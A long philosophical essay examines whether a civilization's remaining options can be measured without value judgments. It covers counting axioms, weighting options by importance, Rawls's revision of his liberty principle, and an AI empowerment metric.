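# Can Remaining Options Be Counted Neutrally? How Describing and Weighting Futures Brings Values into Measures of Optionality

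## What it means to count the options a civilization has left

Optionality is the range of outcomes that a person, a group or a civilization can still bring about. Investors used the word first, to mean the value of being able to decide later. Writers on the long-term future now use it to argue that people alive today should avoid choices that close off futures their successors might want. Economists and philosophers have studied how to measure it, mainly since around 1990, under the name "freedom of choice", usually with small cases such as a traveller choosing how to get to work. To say that one traveller or civilization has more choice than another, or more than it had last year, we need a way to compare sets of possibilities, and it is not obvious that any such method can avoid judging which possibilities are worth having.

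### Options, menus and metrics

An option (or a future, when the chooser is a civilization) is an outcome still within reach. The menu, which economists also call the "opportunity set", is the set of options open at a given moment. A treaty, a war or an invention can add options to the menu or remove them, and settling on one permanent outcome removes all the others.

An optionality metric is any rule for deciding which of two menus leaves more choice, or how much choice a menu leaves. The least disputed rule is containment, which says that a menu with everything on another menu plus something more leaves at least as much choice. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, the economists Basteck and Lojkine (2025) find such comparisons "very compelling" where they are possible. Often they are not, because each menu has something the other lacks. In those cases, Basteck and Lojkine count the distinct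 outcomes on each menu, a rule that Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu derived from three axioms in 1990.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) designed a more elaborate metric for AI systems meant to keep the people around them powerful. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates C, the probability that she would attain it, discounted for delay. It then computes her power as I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summing over all her possible goals. The exponent ζ is larger than 1, so a goal she is certain to attain adds more to the sum than two goals she has an even chance of attaining. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. When everything is certain, the formula therefore ranks menus exactly as a plain count would.

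Counting the options a civilization has left requires individuation, which means deciding whether two descriptions refer to one option or two. Any two complete histories of the next thousand years differ in something, if only in where a leaf fell, so counting every fully detailed future separately would give an astronomically large and useless number. Individuation instead groups all possible futures into kinds, each of which counts as a single option. This grouping is called a partition. It may be fine, with many narrow kinds, or coarse, with a few broad ones.

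In the standard example, a traveller who can already go by blue car is also offered a red one. The plain count of her options rises by one, although hardly anybody would call her much freer. Basteck and Lojkine treat two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under every preference that the model allows her. The two cars therefore count as one option if colour makes no difference under any allowed preference, but as two if the model allows even one preference for red.

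### Why people want a neutral measure

Berlin (1969) wrote in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and those are technical. A neutral measure of optionality is appealing because it seems to offer a technical question to people who disagree about ends. A devout traditionalist and an enthusiast for space settlement will not agree on what the world should look like in the year 2300, but they might agree not to ruin each other's chances. If someone could measure those chances without taking sides, both could check whether a policy had reduced them.

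International lawyers had a version of this argument decades ago. Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, reprinted a background paper she had written for a climate conference in the 1980s. She imagined a generation that does not know when it will live, and asked what it would want from the others. One of her answers was conservation of options, by which she meant conserving the diversity of the natural and cultural resource base. Because nobody can predict what later generations will value, she argued, the present one should leave them the means to satisfy values of their own. She also required that the principles be acceptable to the world's many different cultures. Two further principles covered the quality of what a generation passes on and fair access to it, so a large stock of options in poor condition, or one that only a few people could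 use, would not have met her standard.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a single user, arguing that an AI system that is unsure what a person wants should protect that person's future options rather than commit to an objective that may be wrong.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill applies the idea of keeping options open to civilization as a whole. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. MacAskill compares this to a teenager who does not know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep possibilities open. He wants to avoid fixing on an ideal society now, because past utopias have so often looked dreadful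 to later readers, but he also wants to avoid dealing with urgent problems one at a time with no sense of direction. Among the conditions that would help a society steer, he lists "Preserving optionality, so a wide variety of futures remain possible."

That line comes under a heading about steering "towards the best states, and away from dystopias". A dystopia is a possible future, so a society that steers away from it for good has one future fewer. This would be a loss if variety were all that mattered, but MacAskill does not say that it is. In a note to the version of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* posted on a discussion forum, MacAskill (2026) defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He provisionally lists optionality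 among the things likely to help. A society with three excellent futures could therefore qualify as a viatopia even if one with three hundred mediocre futures did not.

MacAskill's practical proposals show the same mixture. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he groups several measures under keeping options open and treats steering the trajectory as a separate task. One of the measures is an expiry date for new laws and institutions. His example is Intelsat, the multilateral project behind the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. We can see how such a clause keeps options open without ranking futures. The same group includes preventing autocracy after the arrival of human-level AI, but classifying this measure as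 keeping options open is less neutral. An autocrat can close off many futures, which is why MacAskill puts it there, yet a lasting autocracy is itself a possible future, so preventing it also removes an option.

Indy Johar, who leads work at Dark Matter Labs on new kinds of institution and investment, argues in an essay for the Long Now Foundation that a civilization that wants to last should make preserving and expanding "civilizational optionality" its single strategic focus. He understands this as the capacity to respond to unforeseen shocks. He thinks continuity is not enough, because a civilization could keep its elites, archives and technologies while losing nearly every alternative path of development. He calls optionality "a first-order strategic variable, not a moral preference", and he wants investors to rank uses of capital by their "optionality delta", which is how much each use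 expands the space of possible futures, stabilizes basic systems and lowers the risk of irreversible collapse.

Johar explicitly wants a neutral measure, but he also holds that the space of possible futures is "not enumerable". If so, nobody can calculate an optionality delta by listing futures before and after an investment and subtracting. Comparing them requires some other rule, which he does not supply. He instead describes a society that has optionality as one that stays within safe biophysical limits, keeps its legitimacy, stops inequality from becoming explosive and avoids permanent warfare. Johar can reply that war and collapse destroy later choices, and often they do, but a critic willing to accept some inequality in exchange for faster expansion would see a moral programme in that list and would want to know how many futures each item saves. Johar sensibly insists that the definition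 and valuation of optionality must stay open to revision, and in doing so he concedes that people have to decide what the word covers.

### Two meanings of "neutral"

People who ask for a neutral measure may want one that is value-free or one that is value-neutral, and a measure can be either without being the other. Ian Carter, a political philosopher who has defended the measurement of freedom for three decades, explains the difference in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter, 2021). A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms. It is value-neutral if it does not imply that any one of a given set of ethical positions is superior to the rest. A concept is either value-free or not, but value-neutrality comes in degrees and depends on which positions are in the set. For example, a concept that is neutral between two kinds of liberal may not be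 neutral between liberals and theocrats.

A metric for menus is value-free if someone can compute it without judging what is good or important, and value-laden if its result depends on such a judgment. It is impartial if it favours no particular view of the good, even if it rests on some value judgment. Impartial is the counterpart of Carter's "value-neutral".

Suppose an engineer ranks menus by the most energy that any future on them would use. The rule is value-free, since two people with opposite morals would get the same figures. But it isn't impartial, because it suits those who want expansion and gives no weight to those who hope for a quieter world. Heitzig and Potham's metric is impartial between people's goals but includes a value judgment. Their AI system forms no beliefs about what people actually want, and the formula treats all possible goals alike. The value judgment enters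 when they add up power across people. They openly and deliberately give more weight to gains for the weak than to gains for the strong, because disempowerment is their main worry.

Impartiality matters most to the traditionalist and the space enthusiast. They can accept a shared moral premise as long as it does not decide their dispute in advance. A value-free rule is more useful to an auditor, or to a programmer who has to turn the aim into code, because it spares them moral judgments they may have no authority to make.

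The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2003 that every choice of a metric for opportunity depends on some evaluative standpoint, and concluded that nobody can measure opportunity neutrally. Carter grants that the premise may well be true but denies that it does much harm, because people can have ethical reasons for adopting a measure whose definition contains no ethics, just as they can have moral reasons for wanting an accurate census. This reply succeeds as a defence of value-free definitions, but it is less helpful to someone who hopes that opponents will accept the resulting number, because those opponents may reject the reasons for choosing that measure.

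### Plan A and Plan B

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A civilization must decide between two plans, each of which would leave it a different set of possible long-run futures.

Plan A keeps five futures open: three democracies with different constitutions (D1, D2 and D3), a permanent dictatorship (T), and a polity that humans and AIs share (M). Plan B keeps four: D1, M, a confederation of separate cultures (C), and an agrarian world (G). We cannot rank the plans by containment, because only A includes D2, D3 and T, and only B includes C and G.

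If each future is counted separately, A has five and B has four. An observer who treats the three democracies as versions of one future counts three in A (democracy, T and M) and still four in B. Another observer keeps the democracies separate but doesn't count T, the permanent dictatorship, so the plans tie at four. Someone who merges the democracies and also excludes T counts two futures in A and four in B.

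| How the futures are counted | Plan A | Plan B | Which leaves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 5 | 4 | A |
| Democracies merged | 3 | 4 | B |
| Dictatorship struck out | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Democracies merged and dictatorship struck out | 2 | 4 | B |

The arithmetic in this exercise is correct throughout, and the facts about what each plan allows stay the same. A more refined formula does not help by itself. If every future is certainly attainable and counts as one possible goal, Heitzig and Potham's measure of one chooser's power gives about 2.3 bits for A's five futures and 2 bits for B's four, but counting the democracies as a single future reverses the ranking.

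A finer partition can change the result as easily as a coarser one. If a historian divides the confederation into three kinds, according to which cultures join it, B rises to six against A's five. Dividing M, the polity on both menus, would not change the lead because both counts would rise equally. The lead therefore depends on how finely people divide the futures that the plans don't share. MacAskill's notes contain a fine partition of this sort. He defines an outcome as the whole history of a society, so even D1 contains many futures, and a benevolent order that a dictator imposed can count as a different and worse outcome than the same order reached fairly.

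So far, "the civilization" has chosen as if it were one person. Suppose that under Plan A a single official will pick the future for a population of a thousand, and that under Plan B everyone will vote. Basteck and Lojkine define a person's menu as the outcomes she can bring about by changing the preferences she reports while everyone else's stay fixed. Under Plan A, the official's menu contains all five futures, and each of the other 999 people has a menu of one, whatever the official picks. Under Plan B, the electorate as a whole can bring about any of four futures, but if the margin is wide, no single ballot changes the result, so each voter also has a menu of one. The individual menus then add up to 1,004 under Plan A and 1,000 under Plan B. But the voters acting together can bring about four futures, while the official's 999 subjects acting together have only one.

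The essays that recommend optionality tend not to discuss this. David Mathers, commenting on the forum version of MacAskill's essay, pointed out that it did not mention the concentration of power or wealth.

Anyone who wants to say which plan leaves more options therefore has to answer three questions. How should people tell futures apart, for example when deciding whether three constitutions count as three options or one? Does a future that nobody ought to want, such as the permanent dictatorship, add to the total? And should the total count the options of the civilization as a whole, of each person in it, or of people not yet born?

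## The case for counting every option equally

The simplest way to compare two menus is to count the options on each. By this rule, Plan A leaves more choice than Plan B, by five futures to four. The rule looks crude because it counts a permanent dictatorship the same as a democracy, but anyone who accepts three modest conditions about very small menus is logically committed to it for menus of every size. Some philosophers add that choice is worth having whatever the particular options are worth, so a measure that depended on their worth would no longer measure choice.

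### Three axioms and a proof

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved the logical result in 1990. The economist James Foster gives a short proof and then loosens the conditions one at a time to see which matter (Foster 2010, in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*).

Let V and W be menus. Write V ≽ W if V leaves at least as much choice as W, V ≻ W if it leaves more, and V ~ W if the two leave the same amount. Pattanaik and Xu assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if V ≽ W and W ≽ U then V ≽ U, and that every menu ranks level with itself. They do not assume that every pair of menus is comparable. Their three axioms are these:

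- **Anonymity:** {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. All menus with a single option leave the same amount of choice.
- **Strict monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Having a second option is always a gain over having one.
- **Independence:** if z is on neither V nor W, then V ≽ W exactly when V ∪ {z} ≽ W ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one, leaves their ranking unchanged.

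The theorem is that only one ranking satisfies all three: V ≽ W exactly when V has at least as many options as W.

The running example shows how the proof works. Without the dictatorship T, Plan A has four futures, D1, D2, D3 and M, and Plan B has D1, M, C and G. Anonymity gives {D2} ~ {C}, and independence lets us add D3 to both sides to get {D2, D3} ~ {C, D3}. Anonymity also gives {D3} ~ {G}, and adding C to both sides gives {C, D3} ~ {C, G}. By transitivity, {D2, D3} ~ {C, G}. Adding the two shared futures, D1 and M, to both sides shows that Plan A without T ties with Plan B. Strict monotonicity gives {D1, T} ≻ {D1}, and adding D2, D3 and M to both sides shows that the full Plan A beats Plan A without T, and so beats Plan B.

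Foster's general proof repeats these moves for menus of any size. To show that two menus of k options offer equal choice, he assumes the result for smaller menus. If the two menus share an option, he removes it, applies the result for smaller menus and puts the option back. If they share nothing, he removes one option from each, which leaves two smaller menus that are equal, and then swaps one removed option for the other as we swapped G for D3. Menus of the same size therefore offer equal choice. A similar argument shows that adding options to any menu increases choice. To compare a large menu with a small one, he takes a part of the large menu that is the same size as the small one. The small menu offers as much choice as that part, and therefore less than the whole large menu.

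The three axioms mention only menus of one or two options and the effect of adding one more, yet together they rank every possible pair of menus, including Plan A and Plan B, which containment could not rank.

### Loosening the conditions

Strict monotonicity is easy to criticize, because it counts any second option as a gain, however bad. Foster replaces it with the weaker condition that a second option never reduces choice. This allows only one new ranking, on which all menus offer the same amount of choice. If a second option adds choice in even one case, anonymity requires that it do so for every pair of options, and menus are again ranked by how many options they contain.

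A subtler doubt about independence is that it works in two directions, and Foster thinks only one is beyond dispute. In that direction, if V offers at least as much choice as W, it still does after both menus gain the same option. The reverse direction implies that if V offers strictly more choice than W, it must still offer strictly more after the addition. But if the new option outclasses everything already on both menus, the old difference might no longer matter.

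When Foster keeps only the upward direction and the weaker monotonicity condition, he gets a family of rankings that count options up to a ceiling k and ignore the rest. With a ceiling of three, a menu of three options and a menu of three hundred count as offering the same amount of choice. Such rankings are possible because a tie at one size carries upward to all larger sizes, but a gain need not.

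| Conditions kept alongside anonymity | Rankings that remain | Plan A (5) against Plan B (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Second option always adds; independence in both directions | Plain count | A ahead |
| Second option never subtracts; independence in both directions | Plain count, or all menus equal | A ahead, or a tie |
| Second option always adds; independence upward only | Count up to a ceiling of 2 or more | A ahead if the ceiling is 5 or more, otherwise a tie |
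| Second option never subtracts; independence upward only | Count up to any ceiling; a ceiling of 1 makes all menus equal | A ahead if the ceiling is 5 or more, otherwise a tie |

Plan B is not ahead in any row. As long as anonymity holds, a menu's rank can depend only on its size, and the other conditions just determine how much size matters. Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom behind the theorem.

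I would not go quite as far as he does in treating the upward half of independence as beyond dispute.

It took us from {D2} ~ {C} to {D2, D3} ~ {C, D3}. A critic could object that a third constitution adds little to a second one but rather more to a confederation of separate cultures. That objection concerns variety, and it leaves open whether options should count equally when they are all quite different.

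### Is anonymity a judgment?

Defenders of the count can say that anonymity makes no judgment about the options. Amartya Sen calls the axiom the "Principle of No Choice". A civilization whose only possible future is T has no choice, and neither does one whose only possible future is D1. The second is much better off, but the ranking compares how much choice they have, not how well off they are. Foster notes that Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the intrinsic value of freedom, not its use as a means to something else.

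This is persuasive for menus of one option, but less so for larger menus, where people do have a choice and the question is how much. The proof uses independence to get from "neither has any choice" to "{D2, D3} and {C, G} leave the same amount of choice". Someone who accepted anonymity only because a single option is no choice may not have expected that conclusion.

Declining to judge between two options is also different from judging them equal. Pattanaik and Xu did not require every pair of menus to be comparable, so {T} and {D1} could have been left unranked. Ranking menus only by containment leaves them unranked, whereas anonymity requires them to be ranked equal. Foster translates the theorem into algebra by writing each menu as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every option that is present. The amount of choice is then the unweighted sum of the row. He also raises the possibility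 of a version without anonymity, in which each option has its own positive weight. The plain count is therefore a weighted count in which somebody has set all the weights to one.

Foster reads the theorem as showing how little anyone can say when they know nothing about the options. If we cannot tell one option from another, the only rankings left are the count, the count with a ceiling, and the ranking that makes all menus equal. The complaint that these rankings ignore quality is then valid but irrelevant, because there is no information about quality to use. Once such information exists, he thinks the burden shifts to supporters of anonymity to explain why the chooser's preferences should be "entirely ignored". He is unenthusiastic about the count in general and refers to its "profound arbitrariness".

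How much this helps with civilizations depends on how ignorant we are. People today know very little about what a confederation of separate cultures would be like after five hundred years, so treating C and G equally may be the best they can do. But they know more about permanent dictatorships, and anyone who lists an option as a "permanent dictatorship" has information that anonymity requires them to discard.

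Counting the options on an agreed list is value-free. Deciding to use that count still requires a justification, and the most developed one comes from political philosophy.

### Value that does not depend on the options

Carter asks why anyone would want to know how much freedom a person has. If freedom mattered only because it lets people do particular valuable things, we could list those things and say how valuable each is. Adding that the person is "very free" would tell us nothing more. Carter credits the philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka with seeing that any measure that scores freedom by the value of the options has this problem. They concluded that talk about overall amounts of freedom is redundant, while Carter concludes that such measures are measuring the wrong thing.

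On his view, freedom also has "non-specific" value, which does not depend on the worth of the particular things a person is free to do. If so, the value of a set of options depends partly on how much freedom it offers, and we have to measure that freedom without considering how good the options are. The same reasoning applies to civilizations. If optionality is only a name for the value of the available futures, people who urge us to preserve it could drop the word and argue about the futures.

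In *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, Pellegrino (2014) eventually rejects the idea, but first discusses an example that shows its appeal. Vasilij lives in Moscow in the 1970s, agrees with the Party about everything and is perfectly happy. Rose lives in New York, spends her free time on communist propaganda and is also perfectly happy. Both do exactly what they want. Suppose being a communist is the only valuable option either of them has, but Rose also has nine worthless ones. Many people still think Rose has the better life. The difference cannot come from the value of the options, so it seems to come from their number.

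The usual reason given for valuing unused and apparently worthless options is that people are often wrong about which options are worthless. Friedrich Hayek, in a text published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, called the institutions of freedom "adaptations to this fundamental fact of ignorance". Garnett (2016), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, lists fallibility first among the reasons liberals give for staying neutral about ways of life. He adds that everyone can gain from the results of other people's experiments, and that it is illegitimate to coerce people for reasons they can reasonably reject. Weiss's case for conserving options also rests on fallibility, since we may be wrong about what later generations will value.

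Ignorance is a good reason for wanting more options, but it is less clearly a reason for counting them equally. One of two difficulties Garnett sees is that people are not equally ignorant about everything. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who accepts that people make mistakes about which freedoms matter but points out that they very often get it right. Garnett therefore gives some extra weight to especially valuable freedoms, and how much depends on how strong we think the reasons for neutrality are.

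The other difficulty is that insurance against error seems to call for variety. If someone is sure that a blue car is the best way to travel but may be mistaken, a train gives her better cover than a red car. Garnett accepts this, and it nearly persuades him to drop number altogether. But he argues that any judgment of variety depends on how options are sorted into kinds, and people sort them according to their own interests and purposes. Since we may be wrong about the sorting too, he keeps number, but only as one component of the measure, alongside variety and the value of particular options. This is the most careful defence of counting that I know of in this literature.

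Pellegrino thinks the number of options has no value of its own, even as one factor among others. He points out that if it did, then for any menu with a valuable option, some larger menu made up entirely of worthless options would be better overall. He calls this the "Liberal Repugnant Conclusion". In his view, freedom has no value in itself but allows other things to have value. An achievement, for example, may be worth more when someone has freely chosen it.

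Carter can answer part of this. He holds that both the amount of freedom and the value of particular options matter, so he need not say that two worthless options beat one excellent one. But if every additional option adds the same amount of value, enough worthless ones will outweigh anything. A ceiling like the one in Foster's weaker theorem would prevent that, because past the ceiling more options would add nothing. But closing off futures would then lose nothing either, as long as enough remained to reach the ceiling, and most advocates of optionality would not welcome that result.

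Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, offers another way to keep quality out of the count, arguing that the quality of a person's options affects how valuable her freedom is but not how much of it she has. An auditor could then report that Plan A leaves more choice but that the choice is less valuable. This defends the count against the charge of absurdity, but a civilization cannot decide which plan to adopt from the count alone.

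In *Choice, Freedom and Freedom of Choice*, Carter (2004) starts from the three axioms and argues that economists and philosophers have either ignored the distinction between freedom and freedom of choice or drawn it wrongly. He wants to measure the extent of physical action open to a person, and does not defend counting items on a list.

### Counting goals when nobody knows which one matters

Heitzig and Potham make ignorance about what people want a design principle for AI systems. In their model, a goal is a set of states of the world, and a person attains it when the world enters one of those states. The person's capability C for a goal is the chance of attaining it, multiplied by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81.

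The formula for her power, I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, follows from a list of axioms, much as the count follows from Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. The axiom that matters most here is neutrality, which applies anonymity to goals. It requires that her power depend only on how many goals she can attain with each degree of capability, not on which goals they are. If her chances of becoming a surgeon and of becoming a juggler were swapped, her power would stay the same.

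The remaining axioms determine the shape of the formula. Under three of them, power rises with every capability, goals with equal capability in two situations do not affect the comparison between those situations, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with neutrality, these three make power depend on a sum with one term for each goal. A preference for reliability makes the terms convex, so concentrating capability on fewer goals increases the sum. If discounting everything equally must also leave the ranking unchanged, each term has to be a power of C, with an exponent ζ above 1. The logarithm comes from a condition about independent spheres of life. Heitzig and Potham want a person's total power to be the sum of her power in each sphere. If she can attain any of four goals at work and any of eight at home, she has thirty-two combinations, and logarithms give her 2 bits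 of power at work, 3 at home and 5 in total.

If we ignore discounting, each certain goal contributes 1^ζ = 1, so k of them give log₂ k bits. Uncertain goals contribute less. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham consider a natural choice, two certain goals give her 1 bit. Four goals with an even chance each give her 0 bits, because each contributes (1/2)² = 1/4, and the logarithm of their sum, 1, is 0. So even the measure for a single person includes a judgment about risk.

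Heitzig and Potham have practical reasons for wanting an AI system that does not need to know what people want. The main alternative is an "assistance game", in which the system starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them from her behaviour. This assumes that she has definite goals and that her behaviour reveals them. Heitzig and Potham cite work suggesting that human goals change and that the same behaviour can fit more than one account of those goals. Their system instead needs models of how people would act if they had a given goal and of how the world responds. Their working hypothesis is that this is enough to make a system both safe and useful. Their argument so far is theoretical, and they leave empirical tests to a companion paper.

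A system that does not know which goal a person has still needs a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world fall under at least one goal on the list, and many different lists would meet that requirement. They suggest drawing the list from what large language models have learned about generic human goals, though an appendix describes a version that does not need a separate list. A list drawn from human writing would reflect what people have tended to want. It might serve someone with a new or unusual aim badly, because the neutrality axiom guarantees equal treatment only for goals on the list.

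### How people rank menus

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people count options. They surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants read about Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, two identical men who needed a low-risk operation and four days of recovery in hospital. Their insurance plans gave them different menus of hospitals. Each hospital had percentage scores for its staff and its comfort, and the quality of the surgery was the same everywhere.

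Each participant compared fifteen pairs of menus, none with more than three hospitals. For every pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan overall. The researchers then matched each person's pattern of answers to the closest of 23 ranking rules, allowing for random error.

When asked about freedom, 68% of participants ranked menus mainly by size, including 38% who followed the plain count. Only 11% ranked them mainly by their best option. When asked which plan was better overall, the share using size-based rules fell to 16%, and 37% went by the best option. The patterns were similar in all ten countries. The fastest quarter of participants were less likely to use the plain count, which suggests it was not a lazy shortcut.

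Several of the comparisons test the axioms almost directly. Most answers fit strict monotonicity. When a second hospital was added to a menu of one, 79% of respondents thought that freedom increased. When the researchers added a terrible hospital, with scores of 20 and 30, to two good ones, 55% still saw more freedom, 30% saw no change and 15% saw less. Anonymity was more controversial. Asked to compare a man whose only hospital scored 80 on both measures with a man whose only hospital scored 60 on both, 55% said the two were equally free, but 42% said the man with the better hospital had more freedom.

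Three of the comparisons also bear on independence, because each step from one to the next adds the same hospital to both menus. The share of people who saw equal freedom stayed fairly steady, going from 65% to 63% and then to 72%, though some people may have changed their minds in opposite directions and cancelled each other out. The share who saw no difference in the overall quality of the plans rose from 39% to 44% and then to 61%. The last hospital added was better than all the others, so the original difference between the menus mattered less. Foster expected independence to fail in this situation.

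People also cared about freedom for more than its results. When participants thought one menu gave more freedom but its best option was no better than the other menu's, they still judged the freer menu better overall 48% of the time. About 85% of participants did so at least once. This gives some support to Carter's claim that freedom has value beyond the value of what people choose, although participants were judging other people's menus and had nothing at stake.

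The results are useful but limited evidence about neutrality. Cote argues that disputes over how to measure freedom are really disputes over what freedom is, and if he is right, how people use the word is relevant. People in very different countries mostly use it in the same way, which suggests that a count could be widely acceptable as a measure of choice. This agreement does not make the count value-free or show that the count should guide decisions. When Ferreira and colleagues asked about one man with three mediocre hospitals and another with one excellent hospital, 69% said that the first man had more freedom, but 73% said that the second had the better plan.

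The survey also avoided the disagreements that make a neutral measure attractive. A trustworthy agency had scored the hospitals, and the researchers had listed them separately. Participants did not have to decide whether two hospitals counted as one option, or share the list with someone who thought its best hospital should not exist.

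## The case for weighting options by their importance

People who reject anonymity can still add options up. They give each option a weight for how much it matters and compare menus by the sum of the weights. For Plan A and Plan B, the shared futures D1 and M cancel out, so A leads if D2, D3 and T together weigh more than C and G. A student of constitutions might give D2 and D3 a weight of 3 each and everything else 1, which puts A ahead by 7 to 2 on the unshared futures. Somebody who fears that one culture will swallow the rest might give C a weight of 5 and everything else 1, and then B leads by 6 to 3. (Both give the dictatorship a 1 here. Whether a bad future should add anything is a separate question.)

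Advocates of weights accept this dependence on judgment because they think ignoring importance leads to absurd results. The best-known example comes from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's essay *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979). Negative liberty is the absence of obstacles that other people put in someone's way.

### Traffic lights and religion

Taylor compares Britain with the communist Albania of the 1970s. Albania had outlawed religion, while Londoners could worship as they pleased. But London had many more traffic lights. Nearly everyone in the city had to stop at them every day, whereas only some Londoners practised a religion in public, and most of those did so once a week. Ivison (2008), in *Foucault's Hobbes and the Concept of Liberty*, retells the example and adds tax laws to the list of British restrictions. We can set out the argument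 in steps:

1. If a country's freedom depends only on how many acts its people can perform without anyone stopping them, the country that stops fewer acts is freer.
2. Albania stopped fewer acts than Britain.
3. Britain was nevertheless the freer country.
4. Freedom therefore depends on more than the number of acts.
5. What best explains the verdict for Britain is that religion matters more to people than driving without stops.
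6. Comparisons of freedom therefore rest on judgments about importance.

Ivison concludes that no neutral account of "free acts" underlies these judgments. He also makes a more cautious claim, that separating, weighing and comparing all the acts open to someone is too hard. The cautious claim fits poorly with the example. Taylor's objection to counting acts depends on the count having a definite result, namely that Albania comes out freer. If nobody can do the count, step 2 has no support.

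The example also applies to civilizations. Suppose the three democracies in Plan A differ only in how they elect a second chamber. Losing two of them, D2 and D3, would then be like stopping at a few more traffic lights, while losing the confederation of separate cultures would be more like losing religion.

Carter has two replies. The first is that Taylor has changed the subject from how much freedom people have to how valuable their particular freedoms are. Londoners may have had the more valuable freedoms even if Albanians had more freedom. Ferreira and colleagues found in their survey about hospitals that many people do distinguish the two. But this reply implies that anyone who calls Britain "the freer country" means that it had better freedoms, which is a problem for Carter, who wants a measure that makes literal sense of such remarks.

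Carter's other reply is that a sufficiently fine count might favour Britain after all. He starts from the philosopher Hillel Steiner's formula, F / (F + U), where F is the number of acts a person can perform and U the number that others prevent. As Cote explains, Carter then weights each act by how much space and time its foreseeable consequences take up. He also holds that only physical prevention makes someone unfree to perform an act, so a threat of punishment by itself leaves the act available but removes combinations of acts. Pellegrino, who adopts a simplified version of Carter's measure, accordingly treats options as combinations of acts that a person can perform together.

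Counting combinations of acts changes Taylor's example a good deal. A red light holds a driver at one junction for a minute, and then she can drive on. A state that imprisons worshippers removes every combination of worshipping on Sunday and doing something outside a cell on Monday, and may do so for years. It probably also needs informers and closed borders to enforce the ban, which prevent many other acts. So step 2 is doubtful, at least for the real Albania.

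This reply reaches the right verdict for a questionable reason, because it relies on prisons and border guards and gives no weight to religion itself. We can change the example to remove them. Suppose one government closes every place of worship for the only hour in the week when people would use it, and another makes everyone wait an extra hour a week at junctions, with the same small fine for disobedience. If the two rules stop equal amounts of physical action, Carter's measure treats them alike. Most people would still think the first government had taken away more freedom. Carter would have to fall back on saying that it had taken away something more valuable, and a critic could object that if he can use both replies, no example could ever count against his measure. Carter's best defence is that he has independent reasons for wanting to measure the amount of freedom, so his measure need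 not match every intuition about the word "free".

### How Rawls gave up "the most extensive" liberty

A similar problem led John Rawls to rewrite the first principle of his theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he gave each person an equal right to "the most extensive total system" of basic liberties that everyone could have at the same time. To apply that principle, we need to know which of two systems of liberty is larger.

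The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1973 that comparing the extent of liberty in two systems seldom shows which is better. Rawls had discussed rules of debate, which stop people from speaking whenever they like so that a discussion can take place. Hart replied that under such rules people give up one liberty for another that reasonable people find more valuable, rather than gaining a more extensive liberty. We can rank two systems by extent only when one has every liberty the other has and more, which is rarely the case when liberties conflict.

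In her 1980 essay *The Most Extensive Liberty*, Onora O'Neill argued that no set of liberties is the most extensive. A village could let everyone walk across any field, or let every owner keep walkers out, but not both. Each system may be as large as it can get without contradiction, and neither contains the other, so we can't rank them by containment. We can't rank them simply by counting liberties either, because the number depends on how we describe them. The right to walk across fields is one liberty, or one for each field, or one for each route across each field, and we can subdivide the owners' right in the same way. We have to decide which differences are worth listing before we can say which system is larger.

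Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, credited Hart with finding a serious gap in his theory, which had no satisfactory way to adjust liberties to each other. He conceded that the test of greatest extent was "purely quantitative" and did not treat some cases as more significant than others. His revised principle gives each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme" of basic liberties, which he lists as freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. He also denied that liberty as such has any priority.

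The new test uses two abilities that Rawls calls moral powers: a sense of justice, which citizens use to judge their society's basic institutions, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life. A liberty is more significant the more essential it is to exercising one of these powers or protecting that exercise. Rawls therefore wants full protection for people who advocate revolution, since citizens cannot judge their institutions without hearing such views, but he sees no such significance in defaming a private person. He also distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. Rules of order regulate when people speak, because not everyone can speak at once, whereas a ban on arguing for a religious doctrine restricts what they can say. Similarly, a traffic light regulates movement, while Albania's law restricted conscience.

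Rawls uses importance to decide which liberties go on the list and which one gives way in a conflict, but he does not add up a weighted score. He holds that the scheme of liberties does not maximize anything, not even the exercise of the two moral powers. He calls it absurd to try to maximize the second power by counting how often people deliberately affirm their conception of the good, and he thinks it would be madness to multiply the occasions that call for just actions so that people could perform more of them. He also wants to keep the list short, because every addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential liberties.

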